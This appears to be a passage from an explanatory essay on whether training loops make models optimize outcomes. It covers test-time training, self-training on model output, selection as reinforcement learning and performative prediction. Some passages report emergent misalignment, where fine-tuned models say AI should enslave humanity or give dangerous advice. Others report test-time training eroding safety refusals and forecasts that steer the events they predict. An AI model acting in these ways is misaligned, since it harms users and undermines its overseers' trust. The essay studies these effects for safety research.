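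Another experiment shows how much the results of training depend on the starting weights. Two networks had to tell apart 20 handwritten characters after seeing one example of each. An outer loop had optimized the first network's starting weights for five inner steps, while the second started from random weights. Both then trained for up to 100 steps. The first stayed accurate on new drawings, while the second learned the 20 examples perfectly but did badly on everything else. In the key-value layers that Liu and colleagues tested, by contrast, extra steps lowered the inner loss but made performance worse.

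### Solving the inner problem completely

If more steps made a system more like an agent, the clearest case should be one that optimizes until nothing is left to gain. In *MesaNet* (2025), von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues describe a language model whose layers do this at every token. As in the layers of Sun and colleagues, an inner model predicts values from keys, and here it is a single matrix Φ. Instead of taking a step on the latest pair, the layer uses the Φ that minimizes

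½ Σ_i ζ_i ‖*v*_i − Φ*k*_i‖² + a penalty on large weights

over all the pairs so far. The factors ζ_i let the layer reduce the influence of older pairs.

In the earlier example, where a key of 1 came first with a value of 2 and then with −1, gradient steps moved the weight to 1.5 and then to 0.25. With no forgetting and a negligible penalty, the MesaNet layer sets the weight directly to 2 and then to 0.5, because 0.5 gives the smallest total error on both pairs.

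When Φ is a matrix, the layer uses the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver that needs far fewer steps than plain gradient descent on problems of this type. The layer computes only what the best Φ would output for the current query, not Φ itself. The researchers normally let the solver take 30 steps. When they added a rule that stops it once its remaining error is small enough, the average fell to about 9 steps, and the model predicted text as well as before.

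This optimization brought modest gains. Among models with a billion parameters, MesaNet had an average perplexity of 13.79 over six collections of text. Gated DeltaNet, which takes one gradient step per token, had 13.87, and gated linear attention, which the MesaNet layer becomes if the solver takes no steps, had 14.03. On tests of recalling facts from earlier in the text, MesaNet scored 41.8%, compared with 40.5% for the best of the other recurrent networks and 52.3% for an ordinary transformer.

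Von Oswald and colleagues relate their design to mesa-optimization because training on text prediction determines which problems the layers solve, although engineers supplied the solver. MesaNet fits the 2019 definition of an optimizer better than most networks do. But when it processes a finished text, it only fits keys to values that its outputs cannot affect, and this would still be true with a thousand more solver steps.

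The number of gradient steps is therefore a poor measure of an inner loop's power. One step can in principle carry out any learning algorithm, and a loop that solves its problem completely can still produce only a very good linear fit. The number of steps also doesn't indicate whether the loop optimizes outcomes.

### When the steps add up

The distance bound grows with *T*, so it depends on when the step count resets. *T* is the number of steps on one document if the model returns to its original weights after each document, but it includes every step since deployment if the model keeps its updated weights. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between methods that change a model's state persistently or semi-persistently and methods that use extra computation on an answer and typically leave no lasting change.

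At a learning rate of 0.001 and a maximum gradient length of 1, the weights can move by at most 0.001 in one step, 0.256 in 256 steps and 110 in 110,000 steps. In practice, image classifiers that adapt during use can still drift a long way. Many take gradient steps that reduce the entropy of their predictions, which makes them more confident in whatever they already predict. A model can trivially minimize this loss by assigning every image to the same class with complete confidence, which gives zero entropy.

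In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) ran such methods on long streams of images with gradually changing corruptions, such as noise or blur. The table gives the accuracy of one of these methods, ETA, at three levels of difficulty.

| Treatment of the weights | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.89% | 16.87% | 1.27% |
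| ETA, weights kept throughout | 43.24% | 19.03% | 0.32% |
| ETA, full reset at fixed intervals | 49.47% | 39.42% | 9.77% |

On the hard streams, the model that kept its weight updates did worse than one that never adapted, although the same kind of steps helped when the researchers regularly undid them. The model predicted a wide range of classes at first, but later it predicted only a few, and none of the ten that the researchers were monitoring. Because full resets also discard useful adaptation, Lim and colleagues designed a method that resets only the later layers, and only when predictions start to concentrate on a few classes. With two further corrections, the method raised accuracy on the hard streams to 17.10%.

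Keeping the weights doesn't always end in collapse. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested two methods that take one gradient step per batch on a simpler task with ten classes. They ran 256 batches of heavily corrupted images without a reset and saw no sign of collapse. But Lim and colleagues tracked accuracy over as many as 110,000 batches, so the shorter test can't rule out a slow build-up of errors. Anyone who relies on the number of steps being small needs to know how many the model has taken since its last reset.

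### Narrow training with broad effects

A small update on a narrow topic can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated topics. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that they fine-tuned language models, or trained finished models further, on examples of code with security holes. The models then also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers call emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), a Japanese summary of the work, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, including the answer that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model gave none.

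This also happens outside code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every dataset caused significant misalignment, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than obviously wrong ones.

The updates can also be small. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect in a 14-billion-parameter model with rank-1 adapters on only nine layers. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers train while the original weights stay fixed. For a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000 numbers, a rank-1 adapter has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million. It changes the matrix in the same form as one gradient step on one example, although training an adapter takes many steps. *An Emergent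 Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust emergent misalignment is, uses a setup that multiplies the contribution of a single rank-1 adapter by a scaling factor of 256, much as the later layers multiplied *w* by 1,000.

All of this fine-tuning is parameter fitting on fixed examples. The resulting models can still give dangerous advice.

The spread has limits. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close 822 prompts, most of them unrelated to the fine-tuning data, were to that data in the original model's internal representations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the answers after fine-tuning tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Misalignment was also much weaker when they presented the same content as code instead of advice, and the average drop across their format comparisons was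 52.5%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models and thirteen datasets and reports large differences in susceptibility, with no clear relation to model size. It also cautions that evaluators can mistake lost knowledge for a change in behaviour.

Fine-tuning on thousands of examples is a much larger intervention than one inner step on one document, so these experiments don't establish that ordinary test-time training causes emergent misalignment. The evidence on refusals is more direct. *Test-Time Training Undermines Existing Safety Guardrails* reports that weight updates during inference can weaken a model's trained refusals.

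## Training on text the model has just written

Tandon and colleagues extended TTT-E2E to long answers by training the model on text it has just written. The weights stay the same while the model generates its next 1,000 or so tokens. Once those tokens fill a batch, the model takes one gradient step on them, just as it would on a batch from the prompt, and continues writing with the new weights. If the prompt ended on a full batch, a 400-token answer triggers no steps and a 10,000-token answer triggers about ten. These steps let the model retain some information from text it wrote too far back for its attention layers to reach.

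The step uses the same formula as before and still treats each next token as correct. Somebody else chose the tokens in a prompt, but the software draws the tokens in an answer at random, using probabilities the model assigned. The answer's tokens therefore depend on the model's outputs, but the step uses a data-fixed gradient, which treats them as constants. The outer loop doesn't correct for this either, because its training texts were already finished.

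### Why one step has no preferred direction

Suppose the model can continue a text in only two ways, A and B, and gives A the probability *p* = 0.8. It computes *p* from an adjustable number *z*, called a logit, with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A step that lowers the prediction loss raises the log-probability of whatever the model wrote. The gradient of that log-probability with respect to *z* is 1 − *p* if the model wrote A and −*p* if it wrote B. Writing A therefore pushes *z* up by 0.2 times the learning rate, and writing B pushes it down by 0.8 times the learning rate. The model writes A four times as often as B, so the pushes cancel out on average:

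0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0

The same is true for any number of possible texts and any number of weights:

Σ_x *p*(*x*) ∇log *p*(*x*) = Σ_x ∇*p*(*x*) = ∇ Σ_x *p*(*x*) = ∇1 = 0

The first equality holds because the gradient of log *p* is the gradient of *p* divided by *p*. The last holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. In a longer text, the argument applies to each token, given the tokens before it. An important condition is that the model that wrote the batch is the same one whose gradient the step uses. TTT-E2E meets this condition because the weights don't change while a batch fills up.

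A single training step makes the model more likely to write the text it has just written, which is how it retains that text. The change averages to zero over all the texts the model could have written at that point, so the steps do not systematically favour any subject, style or result.

Steering could still lower the model's expected loss on its own text, because that loss is lower when the text is more predictable. With *p* = 0.8 the expected loss is about 0.50, and with *p* = 0.9 it would be about 0.33. A gradient that also counted how a change in *z* alters the text would push *z* upward at a rate of 0.22. The data-fixed gradient leaves out that effect. The part it keeps is zero on average, so the entire upward push comes from the part it leaves out.

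The result also requires that the software draws tokens with the probabilities the model assigns. Software often samples at a lower "temperature", which favours likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, a model with *p* = 0.8 writes A about 94% of the time. The expected gradient for *z* is the frequency of A minus *p*, so it is now about 0.14 instead of zero, and each step makes the model more predictable on average. This happens without any reward for predictability, because the sampler has increased the share of likely tokens in the training data.

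### How steps without a direction reduce diversity

Even with exact sampling, many training steps in a row can change a model in ways that no single step tends to. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a fair die. Suppose the die is rolled ten times without a 2, then reweighted to match those rolls. The probability of a 2 is now zero, and no later roll can bring it back. Each number has about a 16% chance of being missed in the first ten rolls.

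If a model writes A with probability *p* and B otherwise, and is refitted completely to *N* of its own samples each round, *p* stays the same on average. But *p*(1 − *p*), which measures how mixed the outputs are, shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/*N* per round. If *p* starts at 0.5 and each round uses ten samples, the average of *p*(1 − *p*) falls from 0.25 to 0.225 after one round and to about 0.09 after ten. Every run eventually loses one of the two outputs, because once *p* reaches 0 or 1, the model writes only one output and never trains on the other again. If *p* starts at 0.8, 80% of runs end with only A and 20% with only B, so the average is still 0.8.

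On a larger scale, this is one cause of model collapse, the degradation of models that train on model-generated text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes how common patterns usually take up more and more of the data while rare ones fade. Another cause is that a model may not fit its training data well even when there is plenty of it. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-1B was clearly more confident about text it had generated than about unseen text, while the original model was not. Researchers dispute how severe collapse is in practice. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), later analyses argue that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that the effect may be weaker under realistic conditions.

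*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to testing the zero-gradient argument. Liu and Han repeatedly trained eight language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on their own output. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 prompts, a quality filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those. They measured diversity as the share of four-word sequences that occur only once in the output.

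The results depended heavily on the random seed, the number that determines a sampler's random draws. When every request used the same seed in every generation, the diversity of seven models fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 within three generations. Diversity stayed at 0.98 or above in the same models when each request had its own seed. With a shared seed, the sampler picks the tokens that get favourable draws in many texts at once. Fine-tuning then makes those tokens more probable, and they get the same favourable draws in the next generation.

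Liu and Han describe this with an equation for the probability of a single token. If the draws are new each time, the expected change is zero and the sampling error only spreads the probabilities out, as in the example with A and B. But if the draws repeat, the error has the same sign in every generation and adds up. The effect also persists after the seed stops repeating. After three generations with a repeated seed, every sample from one model contained a certain phrase. When the researchers gave each request its own seed again, 46% of the samples still began with that phrase.

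With separate seeds, five of the eight models drifted slowly. Their output became less like ordinary text, with perplexity rising by a third in the mildest case and about doubling in the worst. The other three became incoherent, although their diversity scores stayed high because incoherent text rarely repeats itself. Sampling noise can't account for all of this, because the models didn't train on exact draws from their own distributions. The sampler cut off unlikely tokens and penalized repetition, and a filter discarded half the texts.

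TTT-E2E takes only a few partial steps on its own text in a single answer, so such drift has little time to build up unless the updated weights carry over between conversations.

### Keeping only the text that succeeds

All of this changes if something selects which of its own texts the model trains on. Suppose a coding assistant can write a function in two ways, A and B, each with a probability of 0.5. The surrounding software tests the function and keeps the text for training only if it passes. A passes 90% of the time and B 30%. The update is still a step that raises the log-probability of the kept text.

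| Output | Chance that the model writes it | Chance that the software keeps it | Gradient for *z* if kept | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.5 | +0.225 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.075 |

The contributions add up to 0.15, so the average step now has a direction. The assistant's overall success rate is

*J* = 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*)

and its derivative with respect to *z* is (0.9 − 0.3) × *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.6 × 0.25, which is also 0.15. This is no coincidence. If *R*(*x*) is the chance that text *x* passes, then

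Σ_x *p*(*x*) *R*(*x*) ∇log *p*(*x*) = ∇ Σ_x *p*(*x*) *R*(*x*)

The left side is the average step on the kept texts, with discarded texts counting as zero. The right side is the gradient of the expected success rate, which reinforcement learning calls the policy gradient. If the software keeps everything, *R* is 1 for every text and the result is zero again. In the example, with a learning rate of 1, a step of the average size raises *p* from 0.5 to about 0.54 and the success rate from 60% to about 62%. (Training code that averages over the kept texts alone would get 0.25 instead of 0.15, because it divides by the 60% that pass. The direction is the same.)

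So an unchanged prediction loss can optimize outcomes when outcomes determine which text the model trains on. Each gradient step still treats its text as fixed. The filter selects for good results, and it may be in a different program from the loss and may not look like part of the learning algorithm.

The same loss can train a model in different directions, depending on which samples are kept. In the coding example, changing only the filter takes the expected step from zero to exactly the policy gradient. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, describes this kind of training differently, holding that fitting action labels "remains supervised learning even when the policy collected them". That is correct as a classification of the loss, and without selection it is also correct about the effect.

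### How far the equivalence goes

The match is exact only while the model is the same one that wrote the texts. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, analysed what happens when a model keeps training on one filtered batch. They apply the inequality *x* ≥ 1 + log *x* to the ratio between the new and old probability of each text, which shows that the fine-tuning objective is, up to a constant, a lower bound on the expected reward. Raising the bound tends to raise the reward, but the bound gets looser as the model moves away from the one that wrote the data.

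For the coding assistant, the bound after one round of data collection at *p* = 0.5 is

0.6 + 0.45 log(*p*/0.5) + 0.15 log((1 − *p*)/0.5)

At *p* = 0.5, the bound and the true success rate are both 0.6 and have the same slope. The bound reaches its maximum of about 0.68 at *p* = 0.75, where the true success rate is 0.75. At *p* = 0.9, the bound has fallen to 0.62, although the true rate has risen to 0.84. Training on this batch therefore stops at *p* = 0.75, which is the share of A among the kept texts. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes the more general point that only dropping failures keeps the model close to the source of its data and limits how much progress it can make before it has to sample again.

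To improve further, the assistant has to sample again. If it writes new functions at *p* = 0.75 and trains on those that pass, *p* rises to 0.90, and another round raises it to about 0.96. Each round triples the odds of A, because A is three times as likely to pass as B. The success rate is then 88%, close to the maximum of 90%. The assistant now almost never writes B, so the selection has also reduced diversity, this time in a direction that the tests determine.

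Qin and Springenberg also tried to close the gap without new samples. They gave more weight to kept texts to which a recent copy of the model assigns a higher probability than the original did. Their version did better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and solved 66.7% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. A tighter bound gave better results, which supports their view of fine-tuning on filtered data as a loose form of reinforcement learning.

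Imitation is not outcome optimization when the model trains on a fixed set of expert answers. The model's own outputs have no effect on which answers are in the set, so training has no outcomes of its behaviour to reward. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) shows that the gradient on such a set can still be written as a policy gradient, but this requires dividing by the probability the model gives to each answer, and the paper presents the comparison as purely theoretical.

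The connection between selection and reinforcement learning is much older than language models. Qin and Springenberg trace it to 1997 work by Dayan and Hinton, and Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) stated it in the title of a blog post, *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*. From 2022 onward, several research groups applied the idea to language models. They had a model generate answers, filtered them with a reward model or an automatic check, and fine-tuned on the answers that passed. *Agent Q* (2024) lists methods by Zelikman, Yuan, Gulcehre, Singh and their colleagues, and reports that these methods tend to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly on reasoning.

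### When people do the selecting

People can do the filtering instead of a program. Users of the image generator Midjourney typically get four images for a prompt and pick one to enlarge. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) point out that only enlarged images went into JourneyDB, a public dataset. They asked what happens if each new model trains to reproduce the images that users picked from the previous model's output.

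They proved that, under their assumptions, the expected reward, a measure of how much users like an image, rises in every round. The rise is at least proportional to the variance of the reward, so it is fastest when the images differ a lot in appeal. If the models train only on picked images, the reward approaches its maximum and all less popular images disappear. The training never uses a reward score or an example of a rejected image.

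*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows the effect in an experiment on small photographs in ten classes. When airplanes were the most preferred class, successive models produced more and more of them. The paper also examines selection by people who want to mislead the model, and finds that mixing in a limited amount of real data does not prevent the damage. The model gets better at passing the filter regardless of who runs it or why.

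Users' tastes may also change in response to what they see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analysed a model in which preferences gradually move toward the current output. If training uses only the images or texts that users pick, any item with a large enough head start comes to dominate the output, and users' preferences settle on it. If each round also includes enough data from a fixed reference set, the system ends up in the same mixed state wherever it started.

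In this analysis the model changes people's preferences, but only as a side effect. No update rewards it for doing so, because each round favours whatever users like at that moment. This depends on when the selection happens. If a company kept only conversations with users who were still subscribing a year later, its filter would also reward changes in taste that make people stay.

### What this would take in a deployed system

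A deployed model can optimize outcomes in this way only if it trains on its own outputs, the results of those outputs influence which ones it trains on, and the changes last long enough to affect what it writes later. TTT-E2E meets the first condition and, within a long answer, the third. As Tandon and colleagues describe it, it does not meet the second, because the model takes a training step on every full batch.

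The software or the users could still add one unintentionally. Suppose users stop bad answers early, and the software deletes the abandoned text and lets them retry in the same session. An answer stopped after 500 tokens never fills a batch, so it never changes the weights, while one that runs past 1,000 tokens does change them. On average, the steps would then favour the kind of text that users don't interrupt. The effect would be small, since a session contains few such steps, unless the product kept its updated weights for all users.

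It is unclear whether any company keeps updating a deployed model on its own successful outputs with a plain prediction loss. The documented examples are mostly training runs before a model's release. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement, and 340 of these papers concern training on data, rewards or other signals that the model itself generates. In nearly all of the surveyed work, an automatic signal drives the improvement while people check the results and decide what to deploy. The public datasets of user-picked images allow a slower version of this process, since they have no effect until someone trains a later model on them. Chen and colleagues also caution that outsiders know only what the leading AI companies publish about their internal work, so the lack of a public example would be weak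 evidence that nobody does this.

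## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A model's outputs can affect its training data even if it never trains on its own text, because people react to what it predicts. As Levmore (2026) notes in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, companies build fewer factories when the Federal Reserve predicts a recession, which makes a recession more likely. Traffic forecasts tend to defeat themselves, because drivers move to the road that an app describes as empty. Both effects occur in medicine. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that flag patients likely to be readmitted. If staff follow up with a flagged patient and prevent the readmission, the forecast looks wrong. But if doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, the patient's death makes the forecast look right. Levmore adds that it is often hard to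 know in advance which effect a prediction will have.

### Whether a public forecast can be right

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, recount the answer that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. Suppose that publishing a forecast *f* leads to the outcome *R*(*f*), where both are between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if *R*(*f*) = *f*, which is where the graph of *R* meets the diagonal. If the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, the graph is an unbroken curve from *f* = 0 to *f* = 1 and has to meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one forecast stays accurate after publication.

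This argument requires continuity. Suppose all the drivers on a road switch to another one once the published chance of a jam reaches 50%, so the actual chance is 80% if the published chance is below 50%, and 20% otherwise. Then no published number is accurate.

In the original *Performative Prediction* paper, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) examined two questions that the 1954 result doesn't cover: whether a learning system would find the accurate forecast, and whether that forecast would have a low loss.

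### Two ways to lower the loss

Suppose a ticket site publishes the probability that a concert will sell out. Fans hurry to buy if the number is high and put it off if the number is low, so the true probability is

*p* = 0.2 + 0.6*f*

For simplicity, the site gives the same forecast *f* for every concert in a long series, and *f* is its only adjustable number. This formula is the site's distribution map, Perdomo and colleagues' term for the function from a model's parameters to the distribution of data that results from using the model. They assume that the map doesn't change over time, so the same forecast always has the same effect.

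The site scores itself by squared error, (*y* − *f*)², where *y* is 1 if the concert sells out and 0 if it doesn't. The expected loss on the data that the forecast itself brings about is the performative risk. Here it is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = 0.20 + 0.20*f* − 0.20*f*²

It also equals (*p* − *f*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true probability, and the second measures how uncertain the event is even for someone who knows that probability.

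| Forecast | True probability | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The only accurate forecast is 0.5, but it has the highest expected loss. If a site says a sell-out is certain, it is wrong by 20 percentage points, but its forecast makes the concerts so much more predictable that its expected loss is still lower than at 0.5.

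Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk to separate these effects. If φ is the model in use and θ is a possible replacement, then

risk of θ on its own data = risk of θ on φ's data + (risk of θ on its own data − risk of θ on φ's data)

The equation is trivially true, but it shows two ways to get a low loss. Learning lowers the first term by fitting the current data better. Steering lowers the term in brackets by moving the data to where the loss is smaller.

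If the site publishes 0.7, 62% of concerts sell out and the expected loss is 0.242. The best forecast on those data is 0.62, which would reduce the loss to 0.2356 if the sell-out rate stayed the same. But publishing 0.62 makes fans less eager, so the sell-out rate drops to 57.2% and the loss rises to about 0.247, higher than it was at 0.7. Publishing 1 instead would have given a loss of 0.38 on the old data, but fans' response would have reduced it to 0.20.

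### Where retraining settles

If the site keeps replacing its forecast with the latest sell-out rate, a forecast that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.74, then 0.644, then about 0.586, approaching 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 produces a sell-out rate of 0.5, so it is a stable point, meaning that the model is already the best fit to the data its own use produces. A performative optimum is a model with the lowest possible performative risk. The site has performative optima at 0 and 1, but neither is stable. If the site published 1 and then retrained, its forecast would move to 0.8 and continue down toward 0.5.

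Perdomo and colleagues proved when repeated retraining reaches a stable point. Their theorem uses three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how much the data can shift when the parameters change. It measures the shift by the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move times how far it moves. For an event that either happens or doesn't, this is just the change in its probability, so ε is 0.6 for the ticket site.
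- γ measures how strongly the loss curves upward as the parameters change. It must be greater than zero everywhere, a condition called strong convexity. For the squared error γ is 2.
- β limits how much the gradient of the loss can change when a data point changes. The gradient here is 2(*f* − *y*), so β is also 2.

If ε is smaller than γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining reaches it from any start. After *k* rounds,

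distance from the stable point ≤ (εβ/γ)^*k* × starting distance

The proof compares two different models. After one round of retraining, the distance between them is at most εβ/γ times what it was, so if this factor is below 1, repeated retraining makes all models converge to a single point. For the site, εβ/γ is 0.6, so the distance shrinks by 40% per round, from 0.4 to 0.24 and then to 0.144.

Retraining can fail if any of the three conditions is missing. Suppose a jam on some road has probability 1 − *f*, because more drivers avoid the road when the forecast *f* is higher. The sensitivity is then 1, which is no longer below γ/β. A forecast of 0.9 leads to jams on 10% of days, the retrained forecast of 0.1 leads to jams on 90%, and the forecasts alternate forever without reaching the stable point at 0.5. The theorem also doesn't guarantee convergence for large neural networks, because their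 losses aren't strongly convex.

Stable points aren't always as bad as the ticket site's. In the road example, 0.5 has the lowest loss of any forecast. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable points and optima are close together when the loss is strongly convex and sensitivity is limited. If the site's forecasts had a sixth of their current influence, so that *p* = 0.2 + 0.1*f*, the stable forecast would be about 0.22 and the optimum about 0.19, and their losses would differ by only 0.001.

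### The term that the gradient leaves out

The site could also take a gradient step after each concert instead of retraining from scratch:

*f* ← *f* − 2η(*f* − *y*)

This is a data-fixed gradient, since it ignores the forecast's influence on *y*. Averaged over sell-outs and empty seats, the gradient is 2(*f* − *p*) = 0.8*f* − 0.4, which is zero at 0.5. The gradient of the full expected loss is 0.2 − 0.4*f*. The two differ by

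(∂loss/∂*p*)(d*p*/d*f*) = (1 − 2*f*) × 0.6

At *f* = 0.7, the data-fixed gradient is 0.16, so a descent step lowers the forecast. Adding the missing term, −0.24, makes the full gradient −0.08, so a step on the full loss would raise the forecast. Data-fixed steps therefore lead to 0.5 from either side, while steps on the full loss lead to 0 if the forecast starts below 0.5 and to 1 if it starts above.

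In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson explain that ordinary training leaves out a forecast's effect on how often each outcome occurs, because it takes the gradient for each observed outcome and then averages. Averaging first and then taking the gradient would include that effect. They proved that ordinary training with small steps settles at an accurate forecast if it starts close enough to it and if a small increase in the forecast from that accurate value would raise the true probability by less.

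Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why gradient steps can converge even though the data keep changing. The gradient would be 2(*f* − 0.5) on data from the ticket site's stable point, but it is 0.8(*f* − 0.5) on the data the site collects. The feedback from fans makes the gradient smaller but doesn't reverse it. In general, gradient steps of a suitable size converge under the same condition as retraining, but more slowly. If each step uses a single concert, the learning rate must also shrink over time, or the forecast will keep jumping around the stable point.

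So the site's training process doesn't reward forecasts for making concerts easier to predict. If it did, it wouldn't settle on the forecast that makes them as unpredictable as possible. The forecasts still affect how many concerts sell out. If 30% would sell out with no published forecast, the stable forecast raises that to 50%. The process produces this large change without selecting any forecast for causing it. Whether such a change is harmful depends on what the forecast is about.

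One remedy is to train only on forecasts that nobody reads until the event is over. The site would then learn the 30% rate. But if it published 0.3, the true probability would rise to 0.38, making the forecast wrong. Treutlein and Hudson conclude that predictors are safest when they only predict things they can't influence. When some influence is unavoidable, they prefer data-fixed training, because it produces accurate forecasts and doesn't optimize the choice among several self-consistent ones.

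### When several forecasts would come true

That choice can matter a great deal. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a bank run. Readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely, and the probability of a run after a forecast *f* is

*f* − 1.5(*f* − 0.1)(*f* − 0.6)(*f* − 0.9)

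The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate if published, so all three are stable points by definition. But retraining moves away from 0.6 unless it starts exactly there. A forecast of 0.55 makes the probability of a run about 0.538, and further rounds lower the forecast to 0.1. A forecast of 0.65 makes the probability about 0.660, and further rounds raise the forecast to 0.9. The sensitivity near 0.6 is above 1, so the theorem's guarantee of a single stable point doesn't apply.

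Two newspapers with the same software and readers could therefore end up with one safe bank and one failing bank because their first forecasts differed by ten points, and both newspapers would see their forecasts confirmed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected under a stable model never contradict it, even if another model would do better.

Data-fixed training can end at either 0.1 or 0.9, depending only on where it starts, and the expected squared error is 0.09 at both. Minimizing the full loss would lead the newspaper to announce a run with certainty. That announcement would cause a run with a probability of 94.6%, and its expected loss would be 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. An unlucky start can therefore lead data-fixed training to the bad stable point, while full minimization leads to the run from any start, provided that it searches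 all the possible forecasts.

### Scoring rules for forecasts with influence

A better loss may not remove the conflict between accuracy and a good score. Forecasters have long used proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to someone who reports the probability they believe, as long as the report doesn't affect the event. Squared error is one such rule, and so is the log loss that language models train on.

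With the log loss, the ticket site would have no reason to publish 0 or 1, because the loss is infinite if such a forecast turns out wrong. But its best-scoring forecast would still be about 0.84, with a true probability of about 0.70 (or, symmetrically, 0.16 with a true probability of 0.30). Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for any strictly proper rule, there is a situation with exactly one accurate forecast in which a different forecast scores better, even if changing the forecast always changes the true probability by a smaller amount. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond, they also found that the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate, unless it lies at the edge of the range.

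For events with two possible outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes. The best forecast balances the gain from steering against the penalty for inaccuracy, so the rule has to make that penalty large relative to the gain. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules. For the ticket site, one could choose a rule that penalizes a small error in proportion to e^(60*p*). The best forecast is then 0.525, and the true probability is 0.515.

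To give this guarantee, the rule has to penalize errors very unevenly. It penalizes a small error about 22,000 times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half, so a model trained with this rule could be inaccurate about events near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any rule with such a strong guarantee has an imbalance of this kind, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule gives the guarantee, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence when that influence is small.

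They also simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes and scored the forecasts by squared error. The average straight-line distance between the five probabilities in the best-scoring forecast and the five true probabilities was 0.10. These were toy models with a simple linear response, so they show that large errors are possible, but not how common such errors would be in practice.

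A scoring rule that enforces accuracy still favours some accurate forecasts over others. When several forecasts would be accurate, either the highest or the lowest gets the best score. An exponential rule like the ticket site's gives higher scores at higher probabilities, so at the newspaper it would favour the forecast of a 90% chance of a bank run. A data-fixed gradient avoids this by changing what training gives credit for, while leaving the score unchanged.

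### The Predict-O-Matic dispute

Similar questions came up about *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a story by Abram Demski, who also wrote the essay on selection and control. In the story, people act on the predictions of a general prediction machine. Readers disagreed about whether such a machine would learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, thought that by default it would not. The machine's model of the world might include a box on a desk that makes good predictions, but the model would represent that box like any other object, without identifying the box's next output as the machine's own. He offered a prize for a convincing account of how such a machine could go wrong.

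Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on learned optimization, replied that training tends to favour simple models. He argued that a machine that has to predict its own effects needs a description of how it makes predictions. Reusing the machinery that makes the predictions is simpler than storing a separate description, so training would tend to produce a machine that uses this machinery as its description of itself. John_Maxwell countered that a system doesn't automatically contain knowledge about itself, just as having a brain doesn't make someone understand neuroscience.

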